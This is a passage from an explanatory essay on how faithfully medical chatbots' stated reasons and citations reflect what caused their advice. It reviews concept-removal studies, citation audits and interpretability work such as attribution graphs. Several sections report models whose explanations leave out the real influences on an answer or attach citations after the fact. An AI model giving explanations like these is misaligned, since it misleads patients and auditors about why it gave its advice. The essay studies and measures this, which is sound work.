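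Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved the answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as a sign that the reasons were unfaithful. The claim holds only for rates. For GPT-5, 5% of removals spoiled a right answer and 31% corrected a wrong one, but it had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. If each question had the same number of steps, there would be about 4.6 harmful removals for every 2.5 helpful ones. The other two models show the same pattern, and the accuracy of all three fell. (For Claude, the paper gives the fall as 1 point in the text and 8 points in a table, and the table fits its other figures.)

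The inference is doubtful in any case, because if removing a cited phrase corrects a wrong answer, the phrase probably contributed to the error and the model was right to cite it.

### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure both sides of the comparison. They use a language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the patient's age or test results, and to write a version of the question without each one. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

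D = Σ P′(y) × ln[ P′(y) / P(y) ]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the full question, and P′(y) is its probability without the concept. In the earlier invented test, 92% of replies recommended emergency care when the woman mentioned her diabetes and 70% did when she didn't. The divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.92) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.08) ≈ 0.21

and it would be zero if the diabetes made no difference. Matton and colleagues then count how often the model's explanations present each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention the most influential concepts most often, and negative if they tend to mention the least influential ones.

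On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o's 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the study doesn't establish that the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations. Newer models have since replaced all three.

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and food. It asks for the best long-term treatment. For three of the concepts in the question, Claude's results were:

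| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status had the largest effect on the answers but never appeared in the explanations. A doctor who read them would check her blood pressure and her refusal of treatment, and would have no reason to think that her mental status mattered most. The effect comes from repeated answers, so it is better evidence than a single changed reply. But the method removes one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated.

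A non-medical example from the same paper shows how a model's explanation can leave out caution learned in training. The question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although the description was no less ambiguous. The mention of income had apparently triggered a refusal to judge, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. Similarly, a chatbot that learned to send nearly everyone to hospital could tell the woman that it was sending her there because of her jaw.

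### Why might removing a cited fact matter more when the answer is wrong?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers, who also ran the earlier test of demographic labels on exam questions, then removed each cited concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of these removals changed the answer. The share averaged 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

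Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a defect in the large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further examination would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. This fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands. The model cited five concepts:

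| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the facial features and the mother's substance use were only after-the-fact justifications for the model's answer.

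The example is less convincing than it looks. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, but the case as printed names neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The facial features are a recognised part of the syndrome, and the model may have used them even though the heart defect alone was enough. The researchers also reworded the question in three ways meant to keep the clinical details, and one version produced a different diagnosis.

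The difference between correct and incorrect answers has at least two explanations besides shortcuts. One is that easy questions contain more redundant clues. Exam writers often include several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them will give the same answer if one is missing. For example, if the OR chatbot from earlier truthfully cited both jaw ache and breathlessness, it would score 0 out of 2 on this test, while the AND chatbot would score 2 out of 2 with the same explanation. The study's results by difficulty fit this reading. The model MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

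The other explanation is chance. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 80% of runs and one other answer in the rest. Two runs of the same question will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so a cited concept could appear to matter even if removing it had no effect. For a model that gives its usual answer in 98% of runs, the figure is about 4%. When Bolla and colleagues measured consistency, they used a setting that lets answers vary, and they describe no control in which they repeated the unedited question as a comparison. If the removal runs used the same setting, questions on which a model's answers vary more would get higher scores through chance alone, and answers probably vary more on questions the model gets wrong.

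The paper reports that scores fall as answers become more consistent, with a correlation of −0.47, and warns that a model can be consistent without being faithful. The warning is sound, but random changes and redundant clues would both produce the same correlation. Random changes also raise the headline figure, while redundant clues lower it.

Further experiments could separate these readings. Repeating the unedited question would show how much the answer varies by chance, and removing all the cited concepts together would test for redundancy. If the answer still stayed the same, a shortcut would be more likely. A 2025 study by Suhana Bedi and colleagues, described by Afolabi and colleagues, provides better evidence of shortcuts. The researchers replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy dropped substantially. A model that had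 worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option, since the diagnosis was no longer listed, although the unfamiliar format may also have made the questions harder.

In Bolla and colleagues' test, 19.2% of cited symptoms changed the answer when removed, the lowest share of any category, compared with 31.8% of anatomical findings. The researchers advise doctors to check whether cited symptoms really determine the answer. However, symptoms are especially likely to be redundant, which would lower their scores on this test. The result therefore may not count against the explanation the woman's chatbot gave, even though nearly everything in her message is a symptom.

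A patient might also ask a second chatbot and treat agreement as confirmation. In this study, two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Much of this difference may lie in which concepts a model happens to list and what it calls them, rather than in how the models reached the answer. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, even though its written reasoning was fairly similar each time.

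### When a reasoning trace is more informative

A trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, according to a reply cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). For example, a hint towards one diagnosis might lead a model to write about the patient's low potassium, and that sentence might then lead it to the diagnosis. The trace would correctly show the last part of the process but omit what started it. Hint experiments count such a trace as a failure, which is fair if the reader wants to know the whole cause but harsh if the reader wants to know whether the potassium mattered.

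A trace should also reveal more when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to finish a long calculation before the first token of the answer. It can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to add up a risk score with twelve items and choose a dose from the total. If the trace contains a subtotal of 14, a tester can change it to 24 and let the model continue. If the dose changes to match, the model relied on the written subtotal, and the trace shows part of how it reached the dose.

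The woman's question can probably be answered without such steps. A model can learn to associate an aching jaw and breathlessness with emergency care, and may give the same advice whether or not it writes a trace first. Many exam questions are similar, and Afolabi and colleagues suggest that MedQA may require only fairly simple reasoning from current models. Poor results on such questions are therefore weak evidence about traces for long calculations or complicated treatment plans. For the same reason, a trace may be least informative for simple, urgent advice like hers.

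Even an incomplete trace can help a safety auditor. If it contains the sentence "The instructions require emergency care for breathlessness with nausea", the auditor can look for that instruction and test the chatbot without it. But if no trace mentions an instruction, the auditor cannot conclude that there isn't one.

### From exam questions to patients' messages

All the experiments on medical explanations described here used multiple-choice questions. So does *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a more recent audit in which nine models are told to reason step by step and finish with the letter of an option. Fixed options make it easy to see whether an answer has changed, but they also give the model information that no patient provides. An exam question also normally contains everything needed to answer it, unlike the woman's message. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that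 a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicts its success on real cases. The faithfulness of its explanations on exam questions may not predict their faithfulness on real cases any better.

One experiment by Afolabi and colleagues did use real messages. They had the three models write short answers to 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The doctors' average ratings for medical accuracy were 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay people's average ratings for trustworthiness were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. For GPT-5, the answers that doctors rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

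The paper calls the doctors' ratings an assessment of faithfulness, but the doctors judged whether the answers were accurate, complete, consistent, suitably urgent and safe. The researchers did not alter the Reddit posts to see which details affected the answers, so the experiment measured the quality of the advice and not what caused it.

Jiang and colleagues call for faithfulness tests that work with free text. An auditor could adapt Matton and colleagues' comparison to the woman's message by asking for reasons with each reply and scoring whether the reply recommends emergency care now. Suppose 48 of 50 explanations mention her diabetes and none mentions her suggestion of indigestion. If leaving out the diabetes lowers the rate of emergency advice by 3 percentage points and leaving out the suggestion raises it by 15, with enough runs to rule out chance, the explanations overstate the effect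 of the diabetes and omit that of her suggestion. The auditor could then record in the hazard log that the chatbot is less likely to recommend emergency care when a patient suggests a harmless cause, and that its explanations do not mention this.

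## Can cited sources support advice whose cause is unknown?

Many chatbots attach links or references to what they write. Suppose the woman with the aching jaw had received these four sentences, each followed by a link to the same guideline on chest pain:

1. Jaw pain, breathlessness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack, even without chest pain.
2. Anyone who develops symptoms like these should call an ambulance.
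3. Diabetes doubles the risk of heart disease.
4. You should seek emergency care now.

If the guideline lists jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack, that part of the first sentence is well founded, whether the chatbot took the fact from the guideline, learned it in training or followed a hidden instruction about something else. A source can therefore justify advice even when nobody knows what caused it. The woman or her doctor can also check a source by reading it, whereas checking a chatbot's stated reasons takes many repeated runs.

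*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what she intends to do. These questions concern the justification for the advice. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) add a question about its cause, which is whether the model used the source to produce the sentence. It makes sense to ask the four questions in this order, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything, and a source that doesn't support the sentence doesn't help the patient even if the model used it.

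### How a citation gets into an answer

A chatbot with no access to documents writes a citation the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time. References have a predictable form, with surnames, a title, a journal and a year, so a model can easily generate a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by putting real documents into the model's input before it answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement. Developers cut the source texts into short passages, and a program gives each passage an embedding, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the program computes an embedding for that too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is

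similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage, q · d is the sum of their products number by number, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the woman's message has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a passage on heart attacks has (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on toothache has (1, 0). The heart passage scores 0.96 and the toothache passage 0.80. If she had mentioned only her jaw, her message might have been at (1, 0), and the toothache passage would have won by 1.00 to 0.60.

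The software then adds the best passages to the model's input, usually with an instruction to cite them. The system that Wallat and colleagues tested splits Wikipedia into 100-token passages, finds 30 candidates for each question by keyword search, reranks them with a second model and keeps the top five. The model then generates its answer in the usual way, and nothing forces the answer to follow the passages.

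Every stage can go wrong. The woman's question about indigestion may bring up only passages about indigestion. A cut after 100 tokens can separate "call an ambulance" from the sentence saying who should call one. The model may add statements that are not in any of the passages. The retrieved papers can also be unsound. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Among those published in the first seven weeks of 2026, about one in 277 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

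Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a separate search for documents that match each sentence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search played no part in producing the answer. They point out that even a system that retrieves documents before writing may discard them and run a new search for its citations. These citations can all look the same on screen, so the woman cannot tell from a number in brackets whether the system found a source before or after writing the answer.

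### Does the source exist?

Models without web access have often failed this check. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, asked four such models medical questions and found that only 40% to 70% of the links they gave worked. Few of the others were old links that had stopped working. The researchers looked up 250 invalid links from each model in an internet archive and found copies of at most 6.5% of the pages.

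Newer models still make such mistakes. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the chatbot's references on orthopaedic questions with the records in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found that 49.34% were fully correct. The paper treats this as an upper bound on how reliable the citations are, because nobody checked whether the studies supported the advice. But the figure may also be too low, because a small typing error counted as much as a seriously wrong detail, and a reader can usually still find a paper when the author's name is missing a letter.

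*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counted only invented references. These accounted for 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Patients who get such answers have no source to check, but at least they won't search for papers that don't exist.

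An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 tested older systems. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots that were free to use in February 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They chose subjects prone to misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They rated half of the answers as problematic, meaning that a lay person who followed one without professional guidance could plausibly be harmed or choose an ineffective treatment.

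The researchers also asked for scientific references, ten at a time according to the science news site ScienceAlert. None of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and the errors included wrong authors, broken links and invented papers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a median completeness score of 40%. The researchers accept that their adversarial questions may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The woman's question was ordinary, so the audit is a poor guide to how often she would get bad advice.

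Tools that search a medical library do much better on this check. OpenEvidence, the best-known example, answers clinicians' questions from selected sources. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, cites the company's report that more than 40% of US physicians consult the tool daily. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed no invented references and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

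If each reference had an independent 0.06% chance of being invented, the probability of finding no invented references among 4,979 would be (1 − 0.0006)⁴⁹⁷⁹, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.06%, at least for prompts like these. But the answers contained about 33 references each, far more than a doctor with a patient waiting can read. Lotan and colleagues also did not test whether the references supported what OpenEvidence wrote.

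### Does it support the sentence?

A chatbot may cite a real paper that doesn't contain the claim. It may also name one source but link to another that does contain the information. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about Peyronie's disease, had a category for such links. A patient who followed one might wrongly conclude that the claim had no support.

Checking by hand whether sources support an answer is slow, so Wu and colleagues built a program called SourceCheckup to do it. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 writes a question from a page on a medical website or a Reddit forum, and the model under test answers it and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and an answer is fully supported only if all its statements pass.

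Three doctors checked 284 of these pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of them, which was higher than the average agreement between the doctors. GPT-4 can still make mistakes, but individual doctors seem to make at least as many on this task.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers citing them. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

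The share of statements that are supported and the share of answers that are fully supported measure different things. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with three statements would be fully supported 0.7³ = 34% of the time. A little over half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. If its answers had three or more statements on average, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of the answers. A patient therefore can't check one sentence and assume that the rest are equally sound or weak.

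A statement passes SourceCheckup if any source in the answer supports it, even if the link beside the statement leads somewhere else. That rule is lenient, but SourceCheckup may also make chatbots look less accurate than they are, because a true statement fails if no cited source contains it. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, nine experts gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 8.9 for scientific accuracy but only 4.5 for source attribution.

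GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results may not describe current chatbots. More recently, Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments and found that it summarised some of its sources inaccurately, according to a notice from a library association, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). The notice gives no error rate. Lotan and colleagues' check could not have found this problem, because a tool can cite thousands of real papers and still misreport what they contain.

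The links in the woman's answer lead to a real document, the guideline on chest pain that the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other societies published in 2021. Comparing it with her four sentences gives mixed results:

| Sentence | What the guideline contains |
|---|---|
| Jaw pain, breathlessness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack | Discomfort in the jaw and shortness of breath can be equivalent to chest pain, and women may be more likely to have nausea as well |
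| Call an ambulance | People with acute chest pain or equivalent symptoms should call the emergency number immediately |
| Diabetes doubles the risk of heart disease | Its subject is how to assess chest pain, not how much diabetes adds to the risk |
| You should seek emergency care now | Nothing about this woman |

The first sentence makes a separate claim about each symptom, and each claim needs its own support. A reader who finds jaw pain in the guideline still has to check the nausea. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that validates an answer one fact at a time and traces each fact to its source.

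The linked guideline makes the figure in the third sentence look authoritative but doesn't support it. That sentence needs a source that compares rates of heart disease in people with and without diabetes. "Diabetes raises the risk" would be easier to support than "diabetes doubles the risk", and just as useful to her tonight.

### Does it apply to this patient?

The second sentence raises a harder problem, because the guideline's advice to call at once is for acute symptoms. The guideline defines acute symptoms as new or changed from an earlier pattern, and stable symptoms as long-standing with a consistent trigger, such as exertion. The woman's jaw has ached for only two days, so the ache looks new, but she did not say when she first became breathless on the stairs. Breathlessness that began this week would strengthen the case for an ambulance, while breathlessness she has had on stairs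 for years would fit the stable pattern better.

The advice in the fourth sentence then depends on two premises. The first, which the guideline supports, is that people with acute symptoms of this kind need emergency care. The second is that this woman has such symptoms. The only evidence for that is her message, and someone has to interpret it to judge whether the ache in her jaw is the kind of discomfort the guideline describes or comes from a bad tooth. No published document can settle this, because none was written with knowledge of her message.

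The same gap appears in most advice to individuals. A guideline covers a type of patient, and applying it means judging that this patient belongs to that type. A validated scoring rule can supply part of that judgement for some patients. A doctor on the phone to this woman would have to make the judgement without a source, but could first ask about her teeth and when the breathlessness began.

A link after "You should seek emergency care now" makes the conclusion look as if it came from the guideline. It would be more accurate to put the link after the general rule and then write something like "You describe a new ache in your jaw, and I am assuming that the breathlessness is new too." The woman could then correct the assumption if it was wrong.

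Country can also matter. In the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, 85% to 93% of the links went to American websites, though this is probably an overestimate because the method counted any ".com" address with no registered country as American. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Taiwan and Oman, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. About 88% of the searches got one of the top two ratings for accuracy. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere (p = 0.02).

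This was a small exploratory study in which the authors did the rating, so the difference may not be reliable. It also matters less for the woman's question than for many others, because the signs of a heart attack do not depend on the country. The emergency number does, and so may the drugs a doctor prescribes later.

### Did the model use it?

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They illustrate the third condition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that can answer without a document may write "Berlin" and then look for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful if the document states that Berlin is the capital, and both incorrect and unfaithful if the document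 is about Berlin's nightlife.

Someone who controls the chatbot's retrieval system could test whether the guideline affected the woman's advice by running her message with and without the guideline passages. But the model almost certainly learned in training that jaw pain can signal a heart attack, so the passages and the training may each have been enough to produce the advice. If 90% of replies recommend emergency care with the passages and 89% without them, the guideline may have had no effect, or it may have led to the advice when present, while the training led to the same advice without it.

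The tester could learn more by changing the document, for example by altering the passage to say that jaw pain without chest pain calls for an appointment the next day. If the replies change to match, the model relies on the passage at least when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the replies still recommend emergency care and cite the altered passage in support, the citation clearly does not identify the source of the advice. A model that ignored the false passage and did not link to it would be handling both the medical advice and the citations well.

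Wallat and colleagues ran a different test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used real questions that people had asked online, with Wikipedia as the source. First they let the model answer and took a short phrase for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin". Then they added that phrase, without any context, to the end of another document and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should not cite one merely because it ends with that phrase.

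| Document with the added phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited the first time | 57% |
| Cited the first time for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer contained the same phrase as the old one. For the random documents, the model cited the altered document in 116 of these 936 cases.

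The claim in the paper's summary that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is too strong. The 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have supported the statement before the researchers added the phrase. The 12% for random documents is therefore clearer evidence that the model sometimes matches words without regard to meaning.

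Cohere's own procedure may contribute to the problem, because the model places citations only after it has drafted the answer. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. The documents can still influence the first draft because they are in the input throughout. Another system might cite differently, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. None of their questions was chosen for its medical content.

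van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find out how it decides whether to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, simple questions with one document each. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document was either a sentence stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda or an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

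The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The measure is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the strength of that preference in one run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activity from the relevant run into the irrelevant one raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, so that component restores half of the difference.

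Whether the model gave a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the document and the question. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to switch citing on or off, even though the question was identical in both. Activity at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors. Amplifying the citation-promoting components by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, and barely affected the accuracy of its answers.

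These results suggest that whether the model cites a document may depend on a process partly separate from the one that produces its answer. If so, a link could appear in the woman's answer because the guideline and her message both contain "jaw". But one weakness of the experiment is that the relevant document both named Uganda and contained the answer, while the irrelevant one did neither. Testing a third document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would show whether the name alone is enough to produce a citation. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot tell how often it cited a document it had not used. They studied one small model, and they list its size and the simple one-document setting among the limitations.

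### Is a correct citation enough for the patient?

The woman could reasonably reply that none of this matters to her. If the guideline exists, supports the general claims and fits her case, she has a good reason to go to hospital. A doctor may also remember a fact from medical school and look up a reference for it afterwards, which doesn't make the reference any weaker. On this view, the fourth check matters only to people who study chatbots.

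Wallat and colleagues reply that medical documents are complex and a simple check for support may miss something important, so people need to know that the model used the documents properly. Many patients cannot judge a guideline written for cardiologists, but they are even less able to judge whether the model used it, because that takes experiments no patient can run. A model that used the guideline could also still misread it. OpenEvidence, for example, retrieves its sources before answering and still misreports some of them. If the woman needs help with the document, she should ask a doctor or nurse to read it.

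A more serious problem is that a system that looks for support after choosing its answer can also find support for bad advice. If the chatbot had agreed that she had indigestion, it could have correctly cited a real page listing nausea as a symptom. It would have left out the guideline on chest pain, which nobody searching for evidence of indigestion would look for, and she might have stayed at home with a heart attack.

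How much a citation should reassure her therefore depends on how easily the chatbot could have found one for wrong advice. Suppose its advice in cases like hers is right 90% of the time, and it can find a correct supporting citation for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After seeing such a citation, the probability that the advice is right is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.914

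or about 91%, hardly more than before. If the chatbot could find such a citation for only 10% of its wrong answers, the probability would rise to nearly 99%. Nobody has measured these rates for her chatbot, and the calculation covers only the presence of a correct citation. Reading the source tells her more, especially if it also lists the conditions that a doctor would need to rule out.

She can partly correct for a one-sided search by asking for the best evidence against the advice and checking it in the same way. If the advice is "seek emergency care", the evidence against it might be that tooth problems also cause jaw pain. That is true but doesn't rule out a heart attack, so waiting still isn't safe. If the advice is "take an antacid", the evidence against it would be the guideline, which would be alarming. Comparing the evidence helps her whether or not the model used either source.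 With symptoms like hers, though, she should do this on the way to hospital.

For her decision tonight, a correct citation is enough to support the general claims, provided that the answer also states how it applies them to her and includes any contrary evidence. She does not need to know whether the guideline caused the advice. A hospital that has to disclose the basis of a recommendation could name the guideline as its justification, but would need other evidence to name it as the cause.

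A safety auditor can't set the fourth check aside so easily, because the auditor has to predict what the chatbot will tell other patients. Suppose cardiologists revise the guideline and the company adds the new version to the chatbot's library. If the model relies on the documents it retrieves, its advice should change too. If it relies on its training and attaches the guideline afterwards, it may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new version.

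## Can looking inside the model reveal the cause?

Changing the woman's message shows how the advice depends on what she wrote, but not what the model computed between reading the message and giving the advice. The immediate cause of the advice may be an intermediate concept, such as a suspected heart attack, that does not appear in her message.

The OR chatbot gives its advice if the patient reports either jaw ache or breathlessness. Suppose either symptom activates an internal unit for "possible heart attack", and this unit triggers the advice. Switching off the unit would change the advice, so someone with access to the unit would find a single cause, whereas deleting words one at a time finds none. They could also distinguish this chatbot from one that gives the same replies because of a hidden instruction. But the explanation for why the unit was active would still be that either symptom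 was enough.

### Splitting the model's activity into units

For each token a model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

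To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of fixed patterns:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, each z is the strength of that pattern, and b is a constant. Training makes the two sides match as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Each pattern is an internal unit. Researchers usually call these units features, although they are parts of the model's activity, not the patient's message. One autoencoder for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 units per layer, of which 100 are active at a time.

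Suppose a model has only two activations, and its patterns are (1, 0) for heart disease, (0, 1) for toothache and (−1, −1) for diabetes. Activations of (2, 0) could mean heart disease at strength 2. They could also mean heart disease at 3, toothache at 1 and diabetes at 1, which add up to the same numbers. The autoencoder gives the first reading because it needs only one unit. That is usually a sensible guess, but the woman does have diabetes and an aching jaw, so the second reading could be right.

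Researchers label a unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is their interpretation, so a unit labelled "heart attack" might respond to medical emergencies in general.

### Linking the units in a graph

*Circuit Tracing* introduced a method that Anthropic's researchers developed for finding out how units affect one another. They build a replacement model, in which interpretable units replace the neurons that process information at each token. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million units to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. The replacement model also copies the original's attention weights for the prompt, so researchers cannot use it to explain why the original moved information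 from one word to another.

The software then calculates how much each active unit directly raises or lowers the activity of later units and the score of one output token. The result is an attribution graph, a network of links from the words of the prompt, through the units, to that token. The researchers remove the weakest links and group units with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the units' activity in the original model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows a path through units for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those units and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph correctly predicted this new answer, which is stronger evidence than a change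 in the answer alone, because almost any damage to a model might change its answer.

In the Dallas tests, the researchers "switched off" units by pushing them past zero, to a negative multiple of their normal activity. This may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, much as deleting words can produce text that no patient would write.

### A diagnosis that was not in the prompt

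One medical prompt in the study describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt does not mention.

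Lindsey and colleagues found that the prompt activated units that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia" or to discussions of the condition. In the graph, the units for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia units, followed by those for blood pressure, while those for pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia units activated units for further signs of the condition, including the two the model was most likely to ask about. Units for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

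The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia units in the original model. The units for related symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia units influenced the choice of question.

After giving its original answer, the model wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia. It had therefore left the diagnosis unstated only when choosing the question, and its stated reason was at least partly faithful. The graph also showed that pregnancy and blood pressure had contributed most.

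Lindsey and colleagues call this a simple, textbook case. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Another example is closer to the case of the woman with the aching jaw. A 45-year-old man has become tired and breathless over a month, has to rest after climbing stairs and has swollen ankles in the evening. The model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Two groups of units favoured that answer, one for heart failure and one for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. The heart failure units received input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles, but the acute coronary syndrome units received only weak input from any of his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing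 the two diagnoses or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced it. Even with full access to the model, they could not clearly trace the suspicion of acute coronary syndrome to his symptoms.

Almost every prompt they studied also had several paths leading to the answer, so overdetermination can occur inside a model as well as in a message. Suppressing one group of units might not change the advice the woman gets, because another path is enough to produce it.

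### From activations to words

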